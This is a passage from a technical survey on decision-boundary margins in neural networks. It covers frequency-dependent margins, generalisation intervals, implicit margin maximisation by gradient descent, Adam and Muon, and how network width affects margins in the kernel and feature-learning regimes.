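Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured the margin separately in different sets of directions, using DeepFool restricted to each set. They first used artificial data with 100 coordinates per example. One direction separated the two classes, and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers reached 100% test accuracy. Its boundary was closest along the informative direction, at a median distance of 2.5. The median distance was 12.4 when the search could use any combination of the other 99 directions, and 102 when it could use only three random directions among those 99.

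For photographs, nobody knows in advance which directions are informative, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split images into wave patterns, from coarse (low-frequency) to fine (high-frequency). In networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the margin was small for coarse patterns and large for fine ones. When they swapped the coarse and fine patterns in every image and trained new networks, the margins largely swapped too. Which directions have small margins therefore depends on the data and not only on the architecture.

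On CIFAR-10 the margins were similar at all frequencies, which suggested that the network also used fine detail. To test this, the researchers removed the finer patterns from the training images, keeping a quarter of the frequencies. A network trained on these blurred images had a large margin for fine patterns and lost only about 3 points of accuracy on the original test images. A network trained on the original images classified only 27% of the blurred ones correctly. Its boundaries were close to the images in the fine-detail directions, so removing the detail pushed images across them.

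This may explain why adversarial training can reduce accuracy. On all three datasets it increased the margin most at high frequencies, and on CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained network seemed to ignore fine detail that the ordinary network used. That detail helps to identify the object, but it is faint enough for an attacker to alter with a small change. Ignoring it therefore increases the margin but loses some information. In the low-frequency experiment, the detail added about 3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is similar to the gap for attacks of length 0.5, though it doesn't prove that the two losses have the same cause.

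### Generalisation intervals

*Neural Expansion* (2026) defines the generalisation interval, which measures how far an input can move in a given direction before the network's classification changes. For an input x₀ that the network correctly assigns to class y, and a direction d, the interval GI(x₀, d) is the largest a for which class y keeps the highest score at every point x₀ + t·d with t between 0 and a. If d has length 1, this is the distance to the boundary in that direction, and the geometric margin is the shortest such distance over all directions.

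The paper gives a lower bound on the interval. Let q₀ be the output margin at x₀, and let J be the matrix of slopes of the class scores there, so that J·d lists how fast each score changes along d. After a step of size a, the scores are

f(x₀ + a·d) = f(x₀) + a·J·d + R,

where R is the error of the linear approximation. Where the ray meets the boundary, class y ties with some other class i. Setting the two scores equal and solving for a gives

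a = (f_y(x₀) − f_i(x₀) + R_y − R_i) / ((J·d)_i − (J·d)_y).

Suppose the absolute values of the entries of R add up to less than δ. The numerator is then at least q₀ − δ. The denominator is at most ‖J·d‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of all the entries of J·d. Therefore

GI(x₀, d) ≥ (q₀ − δ) / ‖J·d‖₁.

The interval is long if the output margin is large or the scores hardly change with movement along d. The bound can be far too low, because its denominator includes changes in all the scores, although only two of them matter. The bound also requires δ to cover the whole distance to the boundary, so it guarantees nothing if the network is so nonlinear over that distance that δ exceeds q₀.

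A second version uses the singular values of the matrix of slopes of the last hidden layer's outputs. Along the direction with singular value σ, the interval is at least

(q₀ − δ) / (√c · ‖W‖ · σ),

where c is the number of classes and ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the last weight matrix. With q₀ = 6, δ = 0, ten classes and ‖W‖ = 1, the guaranteed distance is 0.63 for σ = 3 and 63 for σ = 0.03. The spectral product from the earlier bounds has to allow for the most sensitive direction everywhere, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

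In a network trained on CIFAR-10, only 10 to 15 of these singular values, out of a possible 3,072, were clearly above zero. Adversarial changes exploit the few directions that correspond to them. The five most sensitive directions often contained 80% to 95% of the gradient of the loss, which attacks follow, but only 20% to 40% of the difference between two natural images.

The paper also reports how the intervals changed during training in an MNIST network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 neurons. After one pass through the data, the intervals averaged about 7 and were similar in all directions. After 50 passes, the average was about 11.5, but the intervals in the most sensitive directions had become shorter. Training had moved the boundary away in most directions and closer in the few that largely determine the geometric margin. Some of the insensitivity does not come from training. An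 image has 784 pixels and the last hidden layer has 512 neurons, so there are always at least 272 directions in which a tiny change has no effect on that layer.

Ray coverage, a related measure, is how often the prediction stays constant along straight lines to a test image from training images of its predicted class. For the MNIST network, the prediction stayed constant along 89% of the lines after training and 47% before. It also stayed constant along most lines to images that the networks misclassified, so coverage describes how a network assigns labels but doesn't show whether they are right.

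*Neural Expansion* checked whether such lines run through thin corridors by measuring the distance to the boundary at right angles to 100 of them in a convolutional MNIST network. The median distance was 23, compared with a median line length of 18. This doesn't conflict with the measurements by Paiton and colleagues, who searched for the directions in which the boundary is closest. *Neural Expansion* used random directions, in which even a nearby flat boundary is usually far away.

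### Lengthening and shortening the intervals

Coverage and test accuracy rose together during training, but almost any quantity that improves as a network learns would also rise with accuracy. *Neural Expansion* therefore includes an experiment that changes the intervals directly. For each training image x, the experiment created a new point by moving 8% of the image's length in a random direction. In one group of networks, an extra loss term rewarded an output margin of at least 2.5 for the correct class at the new point. In a second group, the extra term rewarded a confident wrong answer there, while the usual loss still rewarded the right answer at x. A control group had only the usual loss. Each result is an average of three runs.

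| Network | Extra term | Ray coverage | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | None | 78.3% | 87.4% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Right answer nearby | 81.2% | 89.0% |
| MNIST, fully connected | Wrong answer nearby | 60.7% | 75.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | None | 73.8% | 85.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | Right answer nearby | 74.3% | 86.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | Wrong answer nearby | 54.3% | 77.9% |

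The large drops are less informative than they look, because the MNIST network with the "wrong answer" term had a training accuracy of only 73.9%. It had learned the task badly, rather than fitting the training data well and failing to generalise. The gains of 1.7 and 1.1 points are better evidence, although even the control network on MNIST misclassified 13% of the test images, far more than the interpolating networks that Johannsen trained. The experiment supports the idea that distance to the boundary in random directions helps accuracy while a network is still learning, but we can't use it to predict which of two interpolating networks will be more accurate.

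The paper's theoretical argument for the same idea assumes that once the prediction along a line has changed, it never changes back. Under this assumption, longer intervals can't increase the test error. Without it, the error can rise while the intervals stay the same. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 3, all belong to one class, and the only training example is at 0. A classifier that is right from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 has an error of one third, while one that is right only from 0 to 1 has the same interval but an error of two thirds. The assumption is doubtful for real networks, since the paper found that predictions often changed several times along a line between two images of the same digit.

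### Comparing networks along chosen directions

Distance to the boundary is more useful for comparing networks when it is measured only along directions in which new images differ from old ones. The best evidence for this is in *Input margins can predict generalization too*. Across the eight groups of competition networks, the rank correlation with test accuracy averaged 0.24 for ordinary input margins (about 62% of pairs in the right order) and 0.66 for the restricted margins (about 83%). In one group of CIFAR-10 networks, restricting the margins raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.80.

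In one group of fully connected networks, however, the restriction lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.23. In the CIFAR-10 group, networks with two convolutional layers followed a different trend from networks with six, so the same margin went with different accuracies depending on depth. Still, no network in any group combined a large restricted margin with low accuracy, or a small one with high accuracy.

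The directions with the most variation aren't always the right ones for measuring the margin. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* gives a hypothetical case with two classes whose examples lie at distance 1 from a flat boundary. If the examples of each class are spread out mainly along the boundary, the direction of greatest variation runs parallel to it. The restricted margin is then very large, although the examples are still at distance 1 from the boundary. The strong results on photographs suggest that this rarely happens with natural images, but one would have to check other kinds of data.

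Among networks of similar depth that fit the same training images almost perfectly, those whose boundary is farther from the images in the few directions in which the images vary most tend to have higher test accuracy. This can be true even if the boundary passes within 0.1 of every photograph in some other direction.

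## How gradient descent enlarges the margin

For linear classifiers, mathematicians have proved a precise version of the claim that gradient descent leads to a decision boundary far from the training examples. The theorem for neural networks is weaker because it concerns the output margin relative to the size of the weights, which can be large even when the boundary passes close to every training example.

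### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes a single score w·x and predicts its sign. Logistic regression trains it with the two-class cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output margin. If some w gets every training example right, gradient descent on this loss turns w towards the widest-margin direction, the one that a support vector machine would choose. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved this for any starting point and any step size below a limit set by the data.

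The examples nearest the boundary turn w. When an example's output margin m is large, its loss is about e^(−m), and each gradient step adds the example, multiplied by its label, to w in proportion to e^(−m). If the nearest example has an output margin of 5 and another has 10, the nearest counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much. Once w has doubled in length, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. In the end only the nearest examples move w, so w becomes a weighted sum of the support vectors.

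The same exponential makes the process slow. Let ŵ be the shortest vector that gives every training example an output margin of at least 1. It points in the widest-margin direction. If w equals g·ŵ, the nearest examples have an output margin of g, so each step lengthens w by an amount proportional to e^(−g). Solving dg/dt = e^(−g) gives g = log t. The theorem accordingly states that after t steps

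w = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. As the first term grows, the remainder matters less, and the gap between the current margin and the widest one shrinks like 1/log t. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9 and that of 1,000,000 is 13.8, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the gap. Halving it again takes a trillion steps. The training loss falls like 1/t, so the first of those stretches divides it by a thousand.

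*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that w approaches the same direction, still at a rate of 1/log t, even when the steps are too large for the loss to fall smoothly. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that enlarging the steps as the gradient shrinks can improve the rate to log t/√t, which falls by a factor of 16 between a thousand and a million steps. They also found that convergence to this direction fails for losses with heavier tails. With a loss of 1/m, for example, the gradient is proportional to 1/m², so an example with half the output margin always contributes four times as much. Distant examples therefore continue to affect the boundary however long w becomes.

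The theorem assumes a boundary through the origin. Giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1 allows other boundaries, but gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b², where b is the constant term, instead of ‖w‖² alone. In the mango example, this gives the same slanted line as the support vector machine, but on other datasets the line can be slightly different.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines the theorem with the margin bound for linear classifiers. The first and third links are therefore both proven for linear classifiers on separable data, though the guarantee is weak if even the widest margin is narrow.

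Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and kept training after it had fitted the data. Their theorem does not apply to this network. Their validation figures come from images held back from training.

| Passes through the data | Length of last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
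| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. Longer weights make every score larger, including the wrong ones, so the loss on the few misclassified images keeps rising. But the experiment is weak evidence that a growing margin helps. Almost all of the improvement came before pass 400, by which point the network already fitted nearly every training image, and the next 3,600 passes reduced the error by only 0.2 percentage points.

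### Networks with several layers

The result for networks requires homogeneity, which means that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. A ReLU network without added constants has this property, and the power is its number of layers, D. Write θ for the list of all its weights and ‖θ‖ for the length of that list. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied the normalised margin

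(smallest output margin in the training set) / ‖θ‖^D,

which does not change when all the weights grow by the same factor.

The smallest output margin divided by ‖θ‖^D can fall for short periods, so Lyu and Li tracked a smoothed version. Let E be the sum of e^(−m) over the training examples, where m is an example's output margin. The smoothed version replaces the smallest output margin with log(1/E). For three examples with output margins of 5, 5 and 8, log(1/E) is 4.28. If the weights grow until the margins are 10, 10 and 16, it is 9.31. The difference between log(1/E) and the smallest margin never exceeds the logarithm of the number of examples, so it becomes negligible when divided by a growing ‖θ‖^D.

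Lyu and Li proved that under gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the smoothed margin never falls once E is below 1. Every training example is correctly classified at that level. At any moment the weights move partly along their own direction, which lengthens θ, and partly sideways, which turns θ. Lengthening alone multiplies the output margins and ‖θ‖^D by the same factor, so the normalised margin doesn't change. Turning lowers the loss further without lengthening θ, and this further reduction raises the normalised margin.

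In formulas, E falls at the rate r² + s². Homogeneity implies that ‖θ‖·r equals D times the sum of m·e^(−m), which is at least D·E·log(1/E). The relative growth rate of log(1/E) is (r² + s²)/(E·log(1/E)), and this is therefore at least D(r² + s²)/(‖θ‖·r). The relative growth rate of ‖θ‖^D is D·r/‖θ‖. Subtracting the second from the first shows that the smoothed margin grows at a relative rate of at least

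D·s² / (‖θ‖·r),

which is never negative, and is positive whenever the direction of the weights is changing.

For ReLU networks, the proof covers only gradient flow, and for gradient descent with steps of ordinary size it requires a smooth activation. Bias terms in every layer break homogeneity, but in Lyu and Li's MNIST experiments the normalised margin kept rising with or without them. At a constant step size, the margin rose slowly, to about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. With steps that grew as the loss shrank, it reached about 0.0012, and the loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Longer training also increased the measured distance to the decision boundary on both training and test images.

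### Where training ends

A rising margin need not reach the highest possible value. Lyu and Li restated margin maximisation as finding the shortest θ that gives every training example an output margin of at least 1. Rescaling any interpolating network until its smallest output margin is 1 gives θ a length of (normalised margin)^(−1/D), so the shortest θ has the largest normalised margin. Lyu and Li proved that gradient flow approaches the direction of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of this problem, which need not be the shortest θ.

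At a KKT point, θ is a sum of the gradients of the training examples' output margins, each with a coefficient of zero or more, and only examples with an output margin of exactly 1 can have a positive coefficient. To a first approximation, no small change of the weights can then shorten θ without pushing some output margin below 1. The point could be the global minimum of the length of θ under this constraint, a local minimum, or a saddle point. For linear classifiers, the only KKT point is the global minimum. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) shows that the direction of the weights converges for ReLU networks, although Lyu and Li had constructed a homogeneous function for which it circles forever.

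*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows how far from the best this end point can be. Its example has two training inputs, (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), both labelled +1, and a two-layer ReLU network with two hidden neurons. The first neuron starts out active on both inputs with a positive outgoing weight, and the second starts out inactive on both. The second neuron therefore has a gradient of zero and never changes. The first has to classify both inputs alone, so its weights turn towards (0, 1), the direction midway between them, along which each input has a component of only 0.25. The shortest θ of this kind has a squared length of 8, which gives a normalised margin of 0.125.

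If each neuron served one input instead, the squared length would be 3.88 and the normalised margin 0.26. The geometric margin would improve even more, from 0.25 to 1.03. Vardi and colleagues proved that the end point isn't a local optimum, because using the idle neuron even slightly shortens θ. The margin can fall short by an arbitrarily large factor if the inputs point in nearly opposite directions. At a height of 0.01 instead of 0.25, the squared length would be 200 with one neuron serving both inputs and about 4 with one neuron for each.

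The example depends on an unlikely initialisation, in which one neuron is active on both inputs with a positive outgoing weight and the other is active on neither. With normally distributed initial weights, this has about a 0.6% chance of happening. Vardi and colleagues also showed that gradient flow always reaches the largest normalised margin in fully connected linear networks of any depth. In two-layer fully connected ReLU networks, it reaches at least a local optimum, provided that every training example gives every hidden neuron a nonzero input at the end point. Convolutional networks can fail to reach a local optimum even when this condition holds.

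### A larger normalised margin with a closer boundary

For a linear classifier, dividing the output margin by the length of w gives the distance to the boundary. For a fully connected network, the normalised margin, which divides by ‖θ‖^D instead, is only a lower bound on the geometric margin, because ‖θ‖^D is at least as large as the product of the Frobenius norms. Training that increases the normalised margin therefore raises the guaranteed minimum distance to the boundary, but the true distance can increase or decrease.

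Suppose a training set has 2,500 examples, half in each class, and each example is a vector of 10,000 numbers with length 100, at right angles to all the others. One network that fits them has one neuron per example. The neuron for example xᵢ computes max(2xᵢ·x/10,000 − 1, 0), which is 1 at xᵢ and 0 at every other training example, and the network adds these outputs with the sign of each example's label. Changing the predicted class of a training example requires moving it by a distance of more than 25.

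A second network has only two neurons. The weights of one are the sum of the positive examples divided by 10,000, and the weights of the other are the same for the negative examples. The network's output is the first neuron's output minus the second's. Every training example again has an output margin of 1, but an input change of length 2 brings the score of any example to zero. This change subtracts a little of every example of the same class and adds a little of every example of the other class.

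| Network | Squared length of all weights | Normalised margin | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example | about 5,000 | 0.0002 | more than 25 |
| Two neurons | 2.25 | 0.44 | at most 2 |

The network with the closer boundary has a normalised margin more than 2,000 times as large. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved that gradient flow favours such networks. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained on n examples of length √d in d dimensions, with a fixed share of the examples in each class. If the examples are few enough and nearly at right angles to one another, every KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem is a network whose boundary lies within a constant times √(d/n) of every example, although networks with a boundary at a distance of order √d exist. Adding the same small vector to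 every example, with its sign reversed for one class, changes all the predictions. The proof holds for any width and any starting weights that lead to zero loss.

The theorem allows only about d/3 examples when they are exactly at right angles, and fewer the more they overlap. It extends to larger datasets if only a limited number of examples sit exactly at the smallest output margin. In experiments with many more examples than dimensions, the predicted change still altered the network's labels for almost all the examples.

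*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) assumes that the data fall into clusters, that the cluster centres are nearly at right angles to each other, and that all examples in a cluster share a label. On such data, two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow classify new examples accurately, but their boundary lies close to those examples, as it does in the CIFAR-10 networks. The implicit bias therefore produces accuracy on clustered data without moving the boundary as far from the examples as possible.

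The outcome also depends on the activation. In *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero. They trained only the first of two layers, again on data nearly at right angles. For random Gaussian inputs, this requires at least on the order of n² dimensions for n examples. In this setting, the KKT point is unique and has the largest normalised margin, and the decision boundary is flat. With a negative slope of 0.5 and equal numbers of neurons whose output counts towards each class, the geometric margin is at least three quarters of the widest that a flat boundary allows.

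For the 2,500 examples above, the widest flat boundary is at a distance of 2 from the nearest examples, while a curved boundary can be more than ten times as far away. Even under this favourable theorem, gradient flow finds nearly the best flat boundary rather than the better curved one.

### Relying on the simplest feature

Experiments have found a similar preference. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on artificial data in which any one of several coordinates is enough to tell two classes apart. A single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes, while each of the others needs four thresholds because the classes alternate in five bands. After training, shuffling the values of the simple coordinate among the examples reduced every network to guessing. Shuffling all the other coordinates together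 had no effect, so the networks had ignored them.

A classifier that uses only one coordinate cannot keep its boundary as far from the data as one that uses them all. Suppose there are 50 coordinates, and any two examples of opposite classes differ by at least 0.2 on each. A classifier with one threshold on one coordinate can keep its boundary at most 0.1 from the nearest possible examples. But across all 50 coordinates, two examples of opposite classes are at least 0.2 × √50 = 1.41 apart, so a classifier that used every coordinate could keep its boundary 0.7 from the data.

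These results need not contradict the theorem on normalised margins. A network can implement a single threshold with few neurons and little weight, but it needs many more bends in its boundary to use the banded coordinates, so the simple solution may well have the larger normalised margin. The experiments also stopped after a finite time, while the theorem describes a limit. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the bias as a network's output depending mainly on a few directions of its input, and shows that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer. The effect is extreme in artificial data because they contain several perfect predictors of the label, whereas photographs seldom do.

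### Adam, Muon and other optimisers

The margin that training enlarges depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change of the weights. Gradient descent makes the change that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Other steepest-descent methods use a different measure of size. Sign gradient descent, for example, measures a change by its largest entry, so it moves every weight by the same amount, with only the direction set by the sign of the gradient. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, proved that in homogeneous networks each such method raises a smoothed margin normalised by its own measure of size, and approaches a KKT point of the corresponding margin-maximisation problem.

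Gradient descent and sign gradient descent reach different margins even in a linear classifier with a single training example at (3, 1). Gradient descent turns the weight vector w towards (3, 1), which puts the boundary 3.16 from the example. Sign gradient descent turns w towards (1, 1), the direction that gives the example the highest score when the size of the largest weight is fixed, and the boundary is only 2.83 away.

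Practitioners more often use Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Soudry and colleagues found in 2017 that Adam did not reach the widest-margin line on a small dataset. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam approaches a KKT point for the margin relative to the largest weight, as sign gradient descent does. They also studied Muon, a newer optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole and gives all the principal directions of the update equal strength. For Muon, the margin is relative to the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. When they trained two-layer networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, each optimiser did best on the margin that the theory assigns to it.

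Those proofs assume smooth activations, weights whose direction settles, and step sizes that shrink quickly. The last condition matters a great deal. In a second 2026 paper, *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi set the step size proportional to t^α and found three outcomes for Adam in a homogeneous network with D layers.

| Step-size schedule | Range of α for three layers | What Adam's limit favours |
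|---|---|---|
| α below 1/D − 1 | below −0.67 | A large margin relative to the largest weight, in smooth networks |
| α from 1/D − 1 to 1/D − 1/2 | −0.67 to −0.17 | The same, if the gradient settles in a direction with no zero entries |
| α above 1/D − 1/2 | above −0.17, including a constant step size | A large margin relative to a weighted length, with weightings that differ from run to run |

A constant step size is common in practice, and with more than two layers it falls in the last row. There, the loss falls by a factor of e about every 2,000 steps. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, which by default retains 99.9% of its value at each step, so the squared gradients shrink about as fast as the average discounts them. Early gradients therefore fix the relative step sizes of the weights for the rest of training, and the final direction depends on the starting weights. For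 linear networks, Gronich and Vardi proved that no single convex measure of weight size, such as a squared norm, describes where Adam ends up.

Standard software adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the number that Adam divides by. Once the gradients are smaller than that, the constant dominates and Adam behaves like gradient descent. In an MNIST experiment with this constant, the margin relative to the Euclidean length rose late in training for the faster-decaying schedules, but the schedules' margins still differed at the end. Evidence about SGD's margins therefore doesn't necessarily apply to networks trained with Adam.

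### Why large initial weights stall the process

All these theorems describe the limit of infinite training, and the initial weights determine how long training takes to get close to it. Suppose a linear classifier has training examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), of opposite classes. The widest-margin boundary is the vertical line through the origin, at distance 1 from both. The second coordinate of both examples is zero, so the gradient for the second weight is always zero and that weight keeps its initial value. The first weight grows like log t (with the average loss and a step size of 1). If the second weight is large, the margin starts near zero and grows only as the first weight catches up.

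| Initial value of the second weight | Margin after 1,000 steps | Margin after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

With an initial value of 50, gradient descent would need about 10⁶⁰ steps to reach a margin of 0.94. The classifier fits both examples long before that, and the training loss does not show that the boundary is in the wrong place.

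If a corner pixel is 0 in every MNIST training image, the gradient for its first-layer weights is always zero, so those weights stay at their random initial values unless weight decay shrinks them. This is one way a network can end up with a decision boundary that is close to the data in directions in which the data never vary.

Growth is even slower in deeper networks. Lyu and Li proved that, at a constant step size, the weight length ‖θ‖ of a depth-D network grows like (log t)^(1/D). Between a thousand and a million steps, the weights of a linear classifier double in length, while those of a three-layer network grow by only 26%. A three-layer network would need about 10⁸¹ steps to triple the length its weights had after a thousand steps.

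Large initial weights also reduce the relative change in the weights needed to fit the data. If all the weights of a three-layer network are three times as large, a given relative change alters the output 27 times as much. When the initial outputs are small, as they can be if the contributions of many neurons cancel, a tiny relative change is then enough to fit every label. In this case, called the kernel regime, the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features determined by the random initial weights. Gradient descent still widens the margin, but in the space of those features.

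Frei and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 512 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10 using SGD, and found that the scale of the initial weights affected the stable rank of the first weight matrix. Stable rank is the squared ratio of a matrix's Frobenius norm to its spectral norm, which is roughly the number of directions in which the matrix acts strongly. With the software's default initial weights, the stable rank never fell below 74. With smaller initial weights, it quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. Because two runs that differ only in the scale of their initial weights can produce very different networks, any comparison of SGD with random sampling has to specify that scale.

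## What widening does to the margin under gradient descent

A network with 1,000 hidden neurons can compute every function that a network with 100 can, so the best margin it can achieve is at least as large as the smaller network's. It is harder to tell whether gradient descent finds a larger margin as the network widens. This depends partly on how the network's output is scaled, because the scale determines whether training reshapes the hidden neurons or leaves them almost as they started.

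### The best margin cannot fall

Wei and colleagues observed that the best normalised margin can't fall as a network gets wider, because extra neurons with zero weights add nothing to the length of the weight vector. In a linear classifier, however, adding input features can worsen the margin bound because it also makes the inputs longer.

Widening a network can raise its best normalised margin substantially or not at all. In a two-input example from Vardi and colleagues, a second hidden neuron raises it from 0.125 to 0.26, and further neurons add nothing. A two-layer ReLU network never needs more than n + 1 hidden neurons to reach the best normalised margin on n training examples. A neuron affects the training margins only through its outputs on the n examples, which form a point in n dimensions. For a fixed length of the weight vector, the network's outputs are a weighted average of such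 points, and by Carathéodory's theorem n + 1 points are enough to produce any such average. With 32 training images, widening a two-layer network beyond 33 neurons can't raise the best margin, so any further gain has to come from gradient descent getting closer to it.

Wei and colleagues proved that when a small penalty on the length of the weights is added to the cross-entropy loss, the weights with the lowest total loss approach the largest normalised margin as the penalty goes to zero. This happens because, at a given length, a larger margin means a smaller loss. Gradient descent may not find this minimum, but they proved that for infinitely wide two-layer networks, a modified version that in effect restarts a tiny fraction of the neurons at every step finds it in a polynomial number of steps. They left open whether plain gradient descent without a penalty also approaches the largest margin,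 and the example of Vardi and colleagues later showed that it can fail to do so in a network with two neurons.

Their simulations agreed with the theory. In two-layer networks, test error fell and the margin grew as they widened the hidden layer. In another simulation, with 200 artificial examples and large initial weights, plain gradient descent fitted the data within 50 steps. Over 20,000 steps it changed few of the hidden neurons' on/off states, and the network stayed in the kernel regime. Adding a small weight penalty from the same starting point led to more changes in these states, a larger normalised margin and better test accuracy.

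### Why the gains level off in the kernel regime

Consider a two-layer network with m hidden neurons whose output is

f(x) = m^(−p) × [a₁·max(w₁·x, 0) + … + a_m·max(w_m·x, 0)],

with initial weights of ordinary size. If training has to change the output by 1 and the neurons share the work equally, each neuron's own output must change by about m^(p−1). With p = 1/2 and 10,000 neurons, that is 0.01, so the neurons barely move. With p = 1, it is 1 at any width, and the neurons have to change substantially. The choice p = 1/2 therefore leads to the kernel regime in very wide networks, while p = 1 leads to training in which the features move.

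Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, analysed the case p = 1/2. Their inputs have length 1, the output weights are fixed at +1 or −1, and gradient descent trains only the hidden weights. If the hidden weights move very little, almost every neuron stays active on the same examples as at the start. The output then changes approximately linearly with the weights, using features fixed by which neurons were active at the start.

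In this linear model at infinite width, a function v assigns each possible initial weight vector z a direction of change v(z) of length at most 1. The margin is at least γ if some choice of v makes the average of y·(v(z)·x) over the random z at least γ for every training example x with label y, counting zero whenever the neuron is inactive on x. Ji and Telgarsky showed that some positive γ always exists if no two inputs are parallel.

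A network of width m has only m random weight vectors, so the average over all z becomes an average over m neurons. Each term lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average for one example falls more than ε short of its expected value with probability at most e^(−mε²/2), and for n examples the probability that any of them does is at most n·e^(−mε²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

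margin at width m ≥ γ − √(2·ln(n/δ)/m).

For 1,000 examples, 99% confidence and γ = 0.1, the guarantee is as follows:

| Width m | Possible shortfall | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.152 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.085 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.095 |

Widening the network from 10,000 neurons to a million nearly doubles the guaranteed margin, but widening it further can add at most 0.005. If γ is small, the guaranteed margin becomes positive only at much larger widths. For random labels, γ can be as small as about 1/√n. With 1,000 examples that is 0.03, and the guaranteed margin is positive only above about 23,000 neurons.

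The formula gives a lower bound for one particular change of the weights, not the margin of the trained network, and γ is a distance between features, not between images. Ji and Telgarsky also proved that gradient descent fits the training data in this setting, but only for networks wider than a threshold that grows very slowly with n and very fast as γ shrinks. For γ = 0.1, 1,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and a target training loss of 0.01, the threshold is about 8 × 10¹⁴ neurons. Their bound on test error depends on γ and n but not on width, so widening the network beyond the threshold doesn't improve the bound.

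### Training that moves the features

The ceiling γ can be far below the best margin that a network of the same width allows. A standard example is a parity task. Each input has d coordinates, all equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, and the label is positive if the first two coordinates have the same sign. The remaining coordinates are noise. Four ReLU neurons can compute |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|, which is 2/√d for positive inputs and −2/√d for negative ones.

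In the kernel regime the network can't create these four neurons and has to combine random ones that respond to all d coordinates. Telgarsky (2022) estimated in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* that the kernel margin for this task is of order 1/d, while the best normalised margin is at least 1/√(8d). Quadrupling d therefore divides the kernel margin by four but the lower bound on the best margin by only two. Widening the network can't close this gap as long as the features stay fixed.

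For p = 1, Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, studied the limit of infinite width, in which a probability distribution over weight vectors replaces the list of neurons. They proved that if gradient flow on a loss such as cross-entropy converges in direction, it reaches the largest normalised margin that any two-layer network can have. This is a global optimum, whereas the theorem of Lyu and Li guarantees only a KKT point. Training only the output weights instead maximises the margin of a kernel method.

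The theorem has strong conditions. Chizat and Bach assumed, but could not prove, that training converges. The starting distribution must include neurons in every direction, and the proof needs a smoother activation than ReLU, such as squared ReLU. The result gives no width or number of steps at which a real network would get close to the limit, although their experiments suggest that finite ReLU networks behave similarly.

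The example of Vardi and colleagues shows why it helps to have neurons in every direction. Its best solution needs one neuron that is active only on the first input and another that is active only on the second, both with positive outgoing weights. If the initial weights are normally distributed, a neuron has a probability of 0.21 of being the first kind and the same probability of being the second. At initialization, at least one kind is missing from 91% of networks with two neurons, 18% of networks with 10 neurons, and about one in 70,000 networks with 50 neurons. A narrow network can still acquire the missing neuron during training if another neuron changes direction, but a wide network seldom needs to.

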